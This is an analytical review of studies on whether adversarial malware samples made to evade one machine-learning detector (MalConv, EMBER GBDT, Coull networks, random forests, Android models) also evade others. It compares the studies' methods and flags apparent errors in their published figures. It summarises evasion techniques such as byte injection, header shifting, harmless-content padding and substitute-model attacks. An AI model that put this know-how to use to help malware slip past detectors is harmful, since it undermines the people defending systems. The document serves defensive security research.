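Suciu and colleagues tested whether files that fooled the EMBER version of MalConv also fooled the Full version, and vice versa. They made all the files with single-step gradient attacks on the end of the file or the unused gaps inside it. In each experiment, at most 2 of 400 files evaded the second model.

All 400 files were attacked, but a file could transfer only if its modified version had evaded the source model and the target model had detected the original. The success rates of the attacks on the source model set an upper limit on how many files met both conditions.

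| Source model and location of the bytes | Files that fooled the source, out of 400 | Transfer rate if 2 of them fooled the target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, end of file | 132 | 1.5% (0.4–5.4%) |
| Full, end of file | 284 | 0.7% (0.2–2.5%) |
| EMBER, unused gaps | 60 | 3.3% (0.9–11%) |
| Full, unused gaps | 112 | 1.8% (0.5–6.3%) |

The first two rows assume the largest budget of added bytes. With the smallest budget, about 52 files fooled each source, so two transfers would give a rate of 3.8%. All these rates would be higher if the target had missed some of the originals, but probably not by much. For the rate in the first row to reach 10%, the Full model would need to have missed 112 of the 132 originals, which is very unlikely for a detector with an AUC of 0.97. So transfer was rare even with the right denominator, though not as rare as "2 in 400" suggests.

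Input length does not explain the failure, because the attacked files fit within both models' input limits even with 10,000 bytes added.

Suciu and colleagues contrast their result with image classification, where earlier work found that single-step attacks transfer well. The difference may arise because each trained model learns its own embedding of the byte values, so a byte that has the desired effect in one model may have an unrelated effect in another. They did not test this idea and left iterative attacks to later work.

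Demetrio and colleagues did test iterative attacks. They made files against five byte-reading networks: MalConv and both versions of the Coull network, each trained separately on two corpora. They then scanned the files with all the other detectors. The table gives the share of altered files that the target still detected, for some of the pairs and three of the six manipulations: Partial DOS, Shift, and Extend, which enlarges the DOS header to make room for new bytes.

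| Source model | Target model | Partial DOS | Extend | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-Lin, private corpus | DNN-ReLU, private corpus | 54% | 20% | 1% |
| DNN-ReLU, private corpus | DNN-Lin, private corpus | 56% | 18% | 14% |
| DNN-Lin, EMBER | DNN-ReLU, EMBER | 68% | 56% | 26% |
| DNN-ReLU, EMBER | DNN-Lin, EMBER | 72% | 78% | 44% |
| DNN-Lin, EMBER | DNN-Lin, private corpus | 57% | 45% | 16% |
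| DNN-Lin, private corpus | DNN-Lin, EMBER | 72% | 61% | 26% |
| DNN-Lin, EMBER | MalConv, EMBER | 53% | 10% | 56% |
| MalConv, EMBER | DNN-Lin, EMBER | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| DNN-Lin, EMBER | EMBER GBDT | 96% | 96% | 99% |

These figures include altered files that failed to fool the source, so they are not transfer rates. There is no matching table for the unaltered files, but Partial DOS offers a rough substitute, since Demetrio and colleagues compare its effect on a detector it was not designed for to almost random noise. A target's detection rate in the Partial DOS column is therefore close to what it would be if the attack had no effect.

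By that standard, Shift transferred well between the Coull networks, and Extend did between some pairs. Transfer was strongest between the two networks trained on the private corpus. With Shift, DNN-ReLU detected only 1% of the files made to evade DNN-Lin, compared with 13% of the files made to evade DNN-ReLU itself.

Demetrio and colleagues suggest that networks of similar design, trained on the same files, learn the same blind spots. The private-corpus pair fits this explanation better than the EMBER pair does. Extend lowered detection only slightly in one direction between the EMBER networks, and not at all in the other. Shift also transferred between the two copies of DNN-Lin at least as well as between the two EMBER networks, even though the copies were trained on different corpora. These results show that transfer doesn't require a shared corpus, though one may help.

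They also propose that Extend and Shift work by moving content that the networks had learned to recognise in a particular place. If moving the content were enough, the source model used to choose the inserted bytes would matter little. The Shift files made against MalConv partly test this, because MalConv's gradient was mostly zero and gave the attack little guidance in choosing those bytes. These files reduced detection by DNN-Lin trained on EMBER from 74% to 56%, but changed the detection rates of the other three Coull networks by at most 8 percentage points. Files made against another Coull network usually had a much larger effect. Moving content may therefore contribute, but the choice of bytes appears to matter more.

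Transfer between the two designs also depended on which design the files were made against. With Extend, MalConv detected only 10% to 27% of the files made against the Coull networks, while those networks detected 61% to 69% of the files made against MalConv. The Coull networks' rates were close to or above their rates for Partial DOS.

### Between byte-reading networks and decision trees

None of these attacks transferred to the EMBER GBDT. It detected between 94% and 99% of the altered files across all six manipulations and five source networks, compared with 96% of EMBER's ordinary test malware at the same threshold. Counting only the files that evaded the source network would not change the conclusion. For example, DNN-Lin trained on EMBER missed 97% of the 104 files altered with Shift, while the GBDT missed about one.

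Demetrio and colleagues give two possible reasons, neither of which they tested separately. First, only about a quarter of the GBDT's features (616 of 2,381) depend directly on the file's bytes. These features cover byte frequencies, byte entropy and strings. Second, the attacks changed very little of each file. If an attack adds 3 KB to a 500 KB program, for example, no single byte value's share of the file can rise by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

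One attack in the study, GAMMA, did work against the GBDT. It adds content from harmless programs and queries the detector to find a selection that works. Here it queried the GBDT itself, so its success does not show transfer. GAMMA added content equal to about 21% of the average file size, while an unsuccessful attack that searched for individual bytes to put in the same place added about 2%. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of using harmless content from the effect of adding more.

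In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) found much more transfer between the same two kinds of detector. Their tool, MAB-Malware, uses only the detector's verdict. It tries combinations of changes, such as appending harmless content or renaming a section, and learns which ones tend to work. Once a file evades detection, the tool removes unnecessary changes. In a test on 5,000 malicious programs, it evaded MalConv with 97.7% of the files MalConv had originally detected, and the EMBER GBDT with 74.4%.

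| Transfer between | Share of evasive files that also fooled the target |
|---|---|
| MalConv and the EMBER GBDT | More than 80% |
| Either of these models and the three commercial products | Less than 7% |

Song and colleagues call the transfer between the two models "quite high" given how different they are. They also found relatively high transfer between two of the three commercial products. Both products' static scanners appeared to use machine learning and to treat the number of sections as an important feature.

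These percentages count only files that fooled the source, as the transfer rate requires. But Song and colleagues' definition does not exclude files whose originals the target had missed. There may have been few such files, because more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines had flagged each of the 5,000 programs. Still, if the reported 80% applies to files made against MalConv, about 78% of them (0.8 × 97.7%) would have evaded the GBDT, more than the 74.4% that the tool achieved by attacking the GBDT directly. The tool's limited number of attempts per file could explain this, but so could counting files whose originals the GBDT had missed.

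Transfer to and from commercial products may have been low because the tool left different changes in files made against different detectors. Appended content was the most important change against MalConv and the GBDT, while very small edits had almost no effect on them. Small edits were often enough to evade the products, so the tool removed the other changes, and the resulting files often contained nothing likely to affect MalConv or the GBDT. Removing unneeded changes may reduce transfer more generally, because a change that has no effect on one detector may affect another.

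*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports an independent test using the same released versions of MalConv and the EMBER GBDT, which came from a 2019 evasion contest. It also introduces a second tool, AMG, which chooses from ten kinds of changes. The test drew on a set of 2,000 malicious programs, and all its files were made to evade the GBDT.

| Tool | Missed by the EMBER GBDT | Missed by MalConv |
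|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 76.1% | 60.1% |
| AMG, trained to choose changes | 53.8% | 11.4% |
| AMG, choosing at random | 36.9% | 7.7% |

Both columns exclude files whose originals the detector had missed. The MalConv column may also exclude altered files that failed to fool the GBDT, but this is unclear. If it does, its figures are transfer rates. If it doesn't, the transfer rate for MAB-Malware is between about 48% and 79%, depending on how many files fooled both detectors, and the rate for either version of AMG is at most about 21%. In both cases, files from MAB-Malware transferred at least twice as often as files from either version of AMG.

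This is the strongest evidence that the attack matters, because the detectors, their training data and their thresholds stayed the same. It does not show which part of the attack was responsible. Both tools can add content from harmless programs, but MAB-Malware reuses content that has worked before, while AMG selects it at random. Trained AMG also increased file size by only 3.6% on average, which may have been too little to affect MalConv.

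*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated platform for testing malware detectors. It also reports high transfer, with transferability scores that peak at about 0.8 when the permitted changes are constrained. The score for a typical pair of detectors could be much lower.

### When the target is already a poor detector

In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that files made to evade one detector are generally less effective against others. They tested MalConv, ssdeep and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Their forest used only the EMBER features that describe bytes, strings and sections. ssdeep is a fuzzy-hashing tool that can match a modified file to a known one, because the short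 fingerprints it computes stay similar when only part of a file changes.

Malware Makeover, an attack that Keane Lucas and colleagues published in 2021, altered the files by replacing instructions with equivalent ones or moving blocks of code within each file. The table shows the share of malicious files that each detector caught before and after the changes.

| Source detector (malicious files) | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
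|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2,765) | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest (1,148) | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep (1,889) | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

ssdeep's initial 100% does not measure its ability to detect new malware. Salman and colleagues had put the fingerprints of the test files in its database, so it was recognising files that it already had on record.

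Transfer from MalConv to ssdeep was low. MalConv's detections fell by 1,158, so at least that many altered files evaded it. Only 81 evaded ssdeep, so the transfer rate was at most 7%. The forest's detections fell by 90, or about 8% of MalConv's drop. This is only a rough guide to transfer, because the forest may have missed more than 90 files that it previously detected while detecting others that it previously missed.

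The results for files made against the forest are much less informative, because the forest did little better than chance on the programs used in that test. Before anyone altered the files, it missed 40% of the malware and flagged 46% of the harmless ones, even though it had classified 97% of files correctly in an earlier test on held-out data from its own training collection. A detector that flagged 60% of all files at random would catch the same share of the malware, with a false-alarm rate only 14 percentage points higher.

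The selection of files may explain much of this drop. Salman and colleagues kept a file only if the attack fooled the forest or ran out of changes to try within set limits. Only 34% of the malicious files and 14% of the harmless ones qualified. Files that the forest already misclassified may have been especially likely to qualify, because the attack would have had little or nothing to do on them.

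A weak source detector gives a poor test of transfer. The forest originally detected only 690 of the 1,148 malicious files, and the attack reduced that number by 158, leaving few successful evasions that could transfer to MalConv. The changes that fool a forest this close to guessing may also differ from those needed to fool an accurate one. The study does not show that files that evade an accurate forest would fail to evade MalConv.

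MalConv's results in this test raise another doubt, because all its counts are identical before and after the attack. It caught 968 malicious files and flagged 32 harmless ones both times. Salman and colleagues also report results for a subset of 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that all three attacks had processed. In that subset, MalConv caught 82 more malicious files after the attack on the forest and flagged six more harmless ones. Both sets of results can be right only if it caught exactly 82 fewer malicious files and flagged exactly six fewer harmless ones among the remaining programs, but a reporting error seems more likely.

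Transfer from MalConv to the forest also appears greater in the subset than in the full set. When the files were altered to evade MalConv, the forest's detection rate fell from 73% to 62%. The forest detected 66 fewer files, while MalConv detected 218 fewer. The forest's loss was about 30% of MalConv's, compared with 8% in the full set. But the forest was weak on this subset too, flagging 37% of the harmless files before any changes.

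Salman and colleagues recommend combining detectors by majority vote, since a file that evades one may not evade the others. In the subset, a vote of the three detectors caught 94% of the unaltered malware and 95% of the files made to evade the forest, but only 76% of those made to evade MalConv and 54% of those made to evade ssdeep. Low transfer was not enough to protect the vote, because MalConv and the forest each missed about a quarter of the malware even without an attack. Once a file had evaded one detector, a miss by either of the others was enough to let it through.

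### Explanations for the conflicting results

Salman and colleagues attribute the low transfer in their study largely to the detectors' use of different features. This is reasonable for ssdeep, which compares fingerprints and uses no learned features, but it does not explain the results of two other studies. The two MalConv models that Suciu and colleagues tested both read raw bytes, but almost nothing transferred between them. Song and colleagues found high transfer between MalConv and the EMBER GBDT, although the two have little in common. No one has isolated the effect of features by training otherwise similar detectors on the same files with different features, so this explanation remains conjecture.

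The type of change made to a file fits the results better. Bytes chosen with a gradient may exploit details of one trained model that another does not share. Content typical of harmless programs could lower many detectors' scores, because they all learn to associate it with safety. This would explain why gradient attacks did not transfer to the EMBER GBDT, while files from MAB-Malware transferred between that model and MalConv.

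Some results do not fit this explanation. Shift, a gradient attack, transferred well between the Coull networks, while files from AMG, which can add harmless content, rarely transferred to MalConv. Suciu and colleagues also found that content copied from harmless programs seldom fooled either the EMBER or the Full model in the first place. Existing studies have tested parts of the explanation, but none has compared both types of change on the same source and target while adding equal amounts of content.

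The amount of added content could explain some of the exceptions. GAMMA added a lot and evaded the GBDT, while AMG added little and had limited success against MalConv. Neither study varied the amount independently in a transfer test, so this is also conjecture.

Detection thresholds may also affect transfer. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Demetrio and colleagues used, the threshold was 0.99 for MalConv and 0.49 for the GBDT. The two detectors' scores are not on a common scale, so these thresholds do not show that the GBDT had a larger safety margin. False-alarm rates are easier to interpret. In the main test by Salman and colleagues, MalConv flagged 8% of unaltered harmless files and the forest flagged 12%. Allowing that many false alarms makes evasion harder and could have reduced transfer. The 0.1% rate makes evasion easier, so it cannot explain why the GBDT resisted. None of these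 studies measured transfer at several thresholds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether the altered files still ran

Counting files that no longer work can make an attack look more useful than it is. Song and colleagues checked for this problem in gym-malware, a tool that Hyrum Anderson and colleagues published in 2018. They applied one change at a time to 50 malicious programs and compared the behaviour of each altered file with that of the original in an isolated environment. Only 93 of the 253 altered files (37%) still ran and behaved as before. When they used their own versions of the changes, 217 of 225 files (96%) passed the same check. Appending content to the end of a file rarely broke it with either tool, and 45 of the 48 files altered this way with gym-malware still worked.

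*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* includes a similar check on 100 harmless programs, because malware may change its behaviour when it detects a test environment. MAB-Malware again did better than gym-malware, but some of the figures are very different from those in the earlier check. Renaming a section with gym-malware left 89 of the 100 programs working, compared with 11 of 47 in the earlier check. Adding a section with MAB-Malware left 75 of 100 working, compared with 39 of 42. The checks used different programs and different criteria for unchanged behaviour, so the share of files found to be broken depends partly on how researchers test them.

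The transfer studies also differed in how they dealt with broken files. MAB-Malware runs each evasive file as its final step and tries again if the behaviour has changed. Suciu and colleagues relied on content injection. Demetrio and colleagues tested their manipulations in a virtual machine during development, but did not run all the altered malware there. The AMG researchers tested each type of change separately instead of checking the finished files.

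Broken files are unlikely to explain the disagreement between the studies. Song and colleagues checked every evasive file and reported one of the highest transfer rates, but they should have found relatively little transfer if broken files were the main reason for high rates. Broken files may still have affected individual results.

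## What substitute models reveal about transfer

In experiments with substitute models, the share of altered examples that also fool the hidden detector has ranged from almost zero to 100%. A theory published in 2018 explains part of this variation. The evidence is limited despite the number of studies, because most use Android programs and nearly all change lists of features without building working files.

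### Agreement on ordinary files

In these experiments, researchers train a target model and give a simulated attacker limited information about it, such as its verdicts or part of its training data. They use that information to train a substitute model, alter malicious examples to fool the substitute, and count how many of the altered examples the target misses. The substitute can be a neural network even when the target is a set of decision trees, and it provides the gradient that the trees lack.

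In an early Windows study, *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) carried out only the first half of this plan. They trained substitutes for the EMBER GBDT and a smaller version of MalConv, using the targets' verdicts as labels, then measured how often each substitute agreed with its target on files neither had seen. Two of the substitutes were image classifiers that took pictures made from each file's bytes as input.

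| Target | Substitute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Boosted trees | 97.1% |
| EMBER GBDT | Nearest neighbours | 89.9% |
| EMBER GBDT | Random forest | 87.7% |
| EMBER GBDT | Single decision tree | 86.3% |
| Small MalConv | Image classifier, pictures of local randomness | 88.7% |
| Small MalConv | Image classifier, pictures of byte values | 82.2% |
| Small MalConv | Network of the same design | 80.1% |

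Copying the target's design gave the best imitation of the trees and the worst imitation of the network.

Two accurate detectors agree on most files because both are right, so most of these percentages are weak evidence that a substitute learned its target's mistakes. The EMBER GBDT was about 97% accurate and the nearest-neighbour substitute 91%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on about 89% of files, close to the figure Ali and Eshete report. The test set for the MalConv substitutes was 83% malware. If the target was 93% accurate on both malicious and harmless files, a substitute that labelled every file malware would have agreed with it about 78% of the time. Only the boosted trees, at 97.1% agreement, clearly reproduced many of their target's mistakes.

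Ali and Eshete write that attacks that succeed on the substitute would also succeed on the target "by transitivity", but they did not test this with altered files. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), which concerns substitutes for commercial antivirus engines, warns against this inference. A substitute may agree closely with a product, and altered files may evade the substitute, even if it has not learned the product's fine-grained boundary between harmless and malicious bytes.

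### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Transfer depends on how a model's score changes when a file changes, which agreement on unaltered files does not measure. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) built a theory of transfer on this dependence in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The theory starts from the target model's loss $\ell$, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. If the loss on a malicious file is high enough, the target classifies the file as harmless.

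The target's gradient, $\nabla \ell$, is the direction in which a small change to the input raises this loss fastest. An attacker without access to the target can't compute it and uses the substitute's gradient, $\nabla \hat{\ell}$, instead. Suppose the attacker makes a change of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction, and the target's loss is close to a straight slope over so short a distance. The loss then rises by

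$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, S \, R, \qquad S = \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla \hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla \ell}{\lVert \nabla \hat{\ell} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert}.$$

*S* is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to its inputs. *R* is the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker with full access to the target would have an *R* of 1, so *R* is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that carries over. With an *R* of 0.3, the transferred change raises the target's loss 30% as much as a direct one would.

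The third factor, variability, is not in this formula. If someone retrains the substitute on a fresh sample of files from the same source, its loss at a given point will change somewhat. Demontis and colleagues define variability as the variance of that loss,

$$V = E_D[\hat{\ell}^2] - \left(E_D[\hat{\ell}]\right)^2,$$

where $E_D$ is the average over possible training sets. When *V* is high, the attack may find a weak spot that exists only because of the particular files on which the substitute was trained, and the target is unlikely to share it.

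The theory predicts that a complex model, meaning one with a lot of freedom to fit its training data, tends to have large gradients, which make it easier to fool as a target. Its loss also tends to be more variable, which makes it a worse substitute. These predictions apply only to models trained with the same learning algorithm. For example, a neural network with smaller gradients than a linear model is not necessarily harder to evade.

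The formula also assumes that both models respond smoothly to the same continuous inputs. Decision trees do not have useful gradients, so neither *S* nor *R* describes them. Byte-reading networks each learn their own embedding, so the gradients of two networks lie in different spaces. Low alignment could explain the near-zero transfer of single-step files between versions of MalConv, but Suciu and colleagues did not measure it, and it is not obvious how they could have with this formula.

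### Tests on Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits and on Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android programs. They represented each program with 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attack could add features but not remove them, because removing one might disable the malware. They trained a complex and a simple version of each type of model and set every threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

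The table gives two sets of results for 1,000 malicious programs. The direct attacks used the smallest of three limits on added features. The transfer results come from a series of attacks that used the largest limit, and show the average share of altered programs that twelve target models missed.

| Type of model | Missed under direct attack: complex | Missed under direct attack: simple | Missed by targets when used as substitute: complex | Missed by targets when used as substitute: simple |
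|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 98% | 27% | 46% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 84% | 57% | 53% | 59% |
| Ridge classifier | 99% | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 49% | 17% | 54% | 60% |
| Neural network | 57% | 36% | 57% | 59% |

Every pair fits the predictions, although complexity made little difference when the substitute was a neural network. The last two columns include programs that never fooled the substitute and the 5% to 13% of malware that the targets missed before any change, so they aren't transfer rates as defined earlier.

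Alignment explained less of the variation in transfer for malware than for digits. For each pair of models, Demontis and colleagues compared *R* with the ratio of the transferred attack's success to the direct attack's. The correlation was 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android programs, so a linear relationship accounts for about 83% of the variation for digits and 48% for Android programs. One reason may be that the Android features can only go from absent to present, which leaves an attack less room to follow the gradient.

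Small changes to digit images raised the error rates of random forests to around 50%. On Android, in the series shown in the table, the forests missed at most 15% of the altered malware, compared with 5% before the attack. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to explain the difference. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 was enough to change the answer. The attack on digits altered almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. The attack on Android programs altered only a few features, and many trees did not use any of them.

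*Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports further tests on Drebin programs, with a neural network as the main target. Their measure matches the transfer rate used here because they started from malware that the target had detected and counted only samples that fooled the substitute. With a single-step attack, the rate depended heavily on how many features the attack could change.

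| Substitute | Transfer rate, tightest limit | Transfer rate, after levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 96% |
| Ridge regression | 5% | 96% |
| Neural network with one layer fewer than the target | 27% | 94% |

The similar network had a large advantage when the attack could change the fewest features, as expected from alignment. When the attack could change more, the simpler logistic and ridge models did slightly better. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that simple models make good substitutes, but a difference of two percentage points is weak support, and the support vector machine, which looks even simpler, did worst.

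When Hu and colleagues averaged three linear models as a substitute, up to 96% of the altered samples also fooled the neural network. Adding a network with the target's own structure to the average cut the rate to 55%. Against linear targets, averages that included a neural network reached at most 12% to 40%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the added complexity. But they did not measure gradients or variability, or test a neural network alone against the linear targets, so the averaging itself could have contributed.

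The transfer rates were probably higher because the substitutes and targets used the same 10,000 features and learned from the same training set, which few attackers would have. In the tables, logistic and ridge regression have identical transfer rates as substitutes at all nine limits with three different attacks, but they gave different results as targets. The two may have been almost the same model when tested as substitutes, or the tables may contain an error.

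McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (*REPLICANT*, 2026) kept the training data separate and varied how the models differed. They used seven Android detectors and three feature sets and also varied the training period, which gave 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. Every change corresponded to a piece of code from a harmless program, with a known effect on the features. They attacked only malware that all the detectors had initially caught.

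When the substitute and target had the same design and features, 59% of the altered malware evaded the target. Training the two on programs from different years did not change this rate. It fell to 45% when the designs differed, 43% when the feature sets differed, and 41% when everything differed. These rates appear to cover all the attacked samples, including any that failed to fool the substitute, so the transfer rate among samples that did fool it could be higher. The rates are averages, and results varied widely between targets. When everything differed, only 4% of samples evaded one detector, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

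A difference in design therefore reduced transfer considerably, but further differences had little additional effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also reports notably less transfer between models of different designs, in tests on substitutes for Google's file-type model.

### A single-step attack on a random forest

Alevcan and colleagues carried out a full substitute-model attack on Windows data. They drew 9,693 training samples and 1,195 test samples from EMBER's 2018 release and reduced each to 30 features, compared with the 2,381 that the EMBER GBDT uses. Their target was a random forest of 200 trees. They trained a small neural network on the forest's classifications and used the network's gradient to alter the test samples, with eight different limits on the size of the change.

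The single-step attack did better than the iterative one at every limit, with a best success rate against the forest of 52.9%, compared with 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that the iterative attack overfits, meaning it exploits peculiarities of the substitute that the forest does not share. The idea comes from image research. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, for instance, interprets the usual gap between an attack's success on its source model and its success on other models as a sign that attacks overfit the source model.

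Their success measure is unusually generous. It counts every test sample that the forest gets wrong after the change, including harmless samples that it flags as malicious. It also counts the 11.8% of samples that the forest already got wrong before any change. Under the tightest limit, the single-step attack's rate was 18.9%, so errors that the attack did not cause could make up nearly two-thirds of it. If all the original errors remained errors, the two best rates mean that the attacks caused errors on about 47% and 38% of the samples that the forest had classified correctly.

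The results for malware alone are similar. At the limit where the single-step attack did best, that attack reduced the forest's detection rate from 89.3% to 47.5%, a loss of 47% of its original detections. The iterative attack reduced the rate to 56.4%, a loss of 37%. The forest was already a weak detector, since its published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 13% of harmless samples. The single-step attack's advantage remains after these corrections, but they do not explain it.

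To support the overfitting explanation, Alevcan and colleagues use a transferability score, which is the attack's success rate against the target divided by its success rate against the substitute. They say that success against the substitute rises with the size of the change, and that the gap between the two models is wider for the iterative attack. Readers can check this with the published numbers, since dividing the success rate against the target by the score should give the success rate against the substitute.

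| Limit on the change | Attack | Success against the forest | Published transferability score | Implied success against the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | Single-step | 18.9% | 0.287 | 66% |
| Tightest | Iterative | 16.0% | 0.242 | 66% |
| Fourth | Single-step | 32.1% | 0.487 | 66% |
| Fourth | Iterative | 27.8% | 0.422 | 66% |
| Seventh | Single-step | 52.9% | 0.802 | 66% |
| Seventh | Iterative | 43.7% | 0.663 | 66% |
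| Loosest | Single-step | 52.7% | 0.800 | 66% |
| Loosest | Iterative | 45.2% | 0.686 | 66% |

The other four limits also give 66%. According to these figures, a twentyfold increase in the permitted change did not affect the substitute's error rate, and both attacks fooled it equally often. This contradicts the statement that success against the substitute rises. The figures are also hard to believe, because the substitute was wrong on only 26% of samples before any change, and its error rate would have had to jump to 66% at the tightest limit and then stop rising. Alevcan and colleagues may have mistakenly divided every rate by the same constant.

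The transferability scores add no information to the success rates they are calculated from. The single-step attack's reported 19% advantage in average transferability is the same 19% advantage it has in average success against the forest. The results would be evidence of overfitting only if the iterative attack did better than the single-step attack against the substitute and worse against the forest, but the table shows no difference between them against the substitute.

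Even a correct score of this kind would not be a transfer rate, because it does not depend on whether the same samples fooled both models. Suppose 66% of samples fool the substitute and 53% fool the forest, which gives a score of 0.8. Between 19% and 53% of all samples could fool both, so anywhere from 29% to 80% of the samples that fool the substitute could also fool the forest.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the iterative attack made smaller changes, by 21% on average. The single-step attack moves each feature by the full permitted amount, while the iterative attack can end up closer to where it started. The iterative attack's changes under the loosest limit were about as large as the single-step attack's under the second-loosest, and the success rates were 45.2% for the iterative attack and 52.9% for the single-step attack. Interpolating between the published rates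 to compare changes of equal size removes roughly half of the single-step attack's average advantage. The other half could still come from overfitting, or from something particular to this pair of models.

Alevcan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.002 for the difference, but this is not conclusive. Their test treats the eight limits as separate observations, although all eight use the same samples and the same two models. A different substitute might also reverse the order. The one they used was only 74% accurate, against 88% for the forest, so it agreed with the forest on at most 86% of the test samples.

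The published values of their composite "resilience index" also don't match its formula. The index combines accuracy under attack, resistance to the attack and the response of a second detector, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust model. It is reported as 55.0 under the single-step attack and 49.8 under the iterative one, which would make the forest more resilient to the single-step attack, even though that attack fooled it more often. Putting the published inputs into the formula gives about 47 and 55 respectively, which reverses the order.

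### From features back to files

Alevcan and colleagues altered lists of numbers that represent PE files but, as they acknowledge, did not turn the altered lists back into files. Some of the lists could not describe any file. Some features are yes-or-no entries, such as whether a program has a digital signature, and an attack that shifts every feature slightly will give these entries values that are neither yes nor no. The number of exported functions appears twice in the list, and the attack can raise one copy while lowering the other.

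They describe their results as an upper bound on transfer. That is reasonable for the same attack on the same two models, since requiring a working file can only restrict the changes the attack can make. The bound does not apply to other methods, and MAB-Malware's working files transferred well between MalConv and the EMBER GBDT.

Changes of this kind may also exaggerate the weakness of decision trees. The attack on the forest shifted nearly all of its 30 features, like the attack on digit images to which random forests were so vulnerable. The changes that Demetrio and colleagues made to real files did not directly affect most of the EMBER GBDT's features, and hardly any of those files evaded it. The two results are compatible because the attack on the forest could affect the outcome at almost every threshold in its trees, while the changes to real files could do so at few of the GBDT's thresholds.

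In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) ran a more realistic feature-space experiment on BODMAS, a Windows dataset with the same 2,381 features as EMBER's second version. Following earlier work, they let the attack change only the 17 features they considered changeable without damaging the file, and only by increasing their values. The simulated attacker had 10% of the target's training data.

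The restriction did not prevent transfer. One fixed change, applied to every malicious sample, fooled the target neural network 78% to 79% of the time under the tightest limit and 96% to 100% under the loosest, depending on the substitute. Under the loosest limit, the 17 features could be raised to any value within the range seen in training. The target must therefore have relied heavily on features that carry little information about what a program does. The test samples came from the target's own training set, but Yang and colleagues report similar results for later malware.

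They did not build the altered files either. A feature that is safe to raise by itself may not be safe to raise together with the other 16, and changing a file to raise one of them may also change features outside the permitted set. The 78% to 100% evasion rates measure how the network responds to altered feature values, and the share of working malware that would evade it could be lower.

Yang and colleagues also found that large changes can make the attack less successful. They paired the network with a second model that detects samples unlike the training data and sends the most unusual ones to a human analyst. When the second model was CADE, the attack's overall success eventually fell as the changes grew. The network still classified the altered samples as harmless, but CADE flagged them because of their extreme values. When the second model was Transcendent, which measures distance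 from the boundary between the two classes, large changes could remain effective because they moved samples far onto the harmless side.

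## What large benchmarks show about robustness

A detector's accuracy on ordinary files does not reliably predict its robustness. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same programs and tested them on altered malware. Five were almost equally accurate on unaltered files, but their robustness scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.80. Differences in training data, which complicate most of the earlier comparisons, cannot explain this gap. The EMBER2024 challenge set, a separate benchmark, tests detectors on real evasion using malware that about 70 antivirus products missed at first, but it does not measure transfer.

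### One training set for 30 detectors

Ponte and colleagues built EXE-Bench from the 749,986 labelled EMBER 2017 programs they could recover. They split these at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The training set of about 600,000 files is one-twentieth the size of FireEye's. Every detector was trained on the same corpus, so the results can be used to compare designs but not to measure the effect of corpus size.

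The six conventional detectors are the EMBER GBDT, MalConv, the Coull network, two other byte-reading networks (NGramConv and AvastConv), and ResNet18, an image classifier that receives each program as a small greyscale picture. The other 24 are versions of the four byte-reading networks that use smoothing, the majority-vote defence of the "certifiable" detectors described earlier. Ponte and colleagues set the thresholds of the conventional detectors to allow 1% false alarms but left the smoothed versions to decide by majority vote, so their false-alarm rates can differ from 1%.

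### Robustness as the area under a curve

For the robustness test, Ponte and colleagues selected 5,000 programs from the test files. They left out packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, because changes might break them. One of their three manipulations overwrites most of the obsolete DOS header, and another inserts up to 4,096 bytes before the first section. The third, GAMMA, can add several megabytes of harmless content in this test. All three use the detector's score to choose among possible changes.

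Ponte and colleagues measure the size of a change by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original file into the altered one. For each size $\varepsilon$, they calculate the share of altered files that detector *f* still catches:

$$DR_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{\#\{\text{files altered with budget } \varepsilon \text{ that } f \text{ detects}\}}{\#\{\text{files altered with budget } \varepsilon\}}$$

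Plotting this detection rate against $\varepsilon$ gives a curve, and the robustness score is the area under it, divided by the largest change in the benchmark:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} DR_\varepsilon(f)\, d\varepsilon$$

The score is therefore an average detection rate over all sizes of change. It ranges from 0, when the detector misses every altered file, to 1, when it catches them all.

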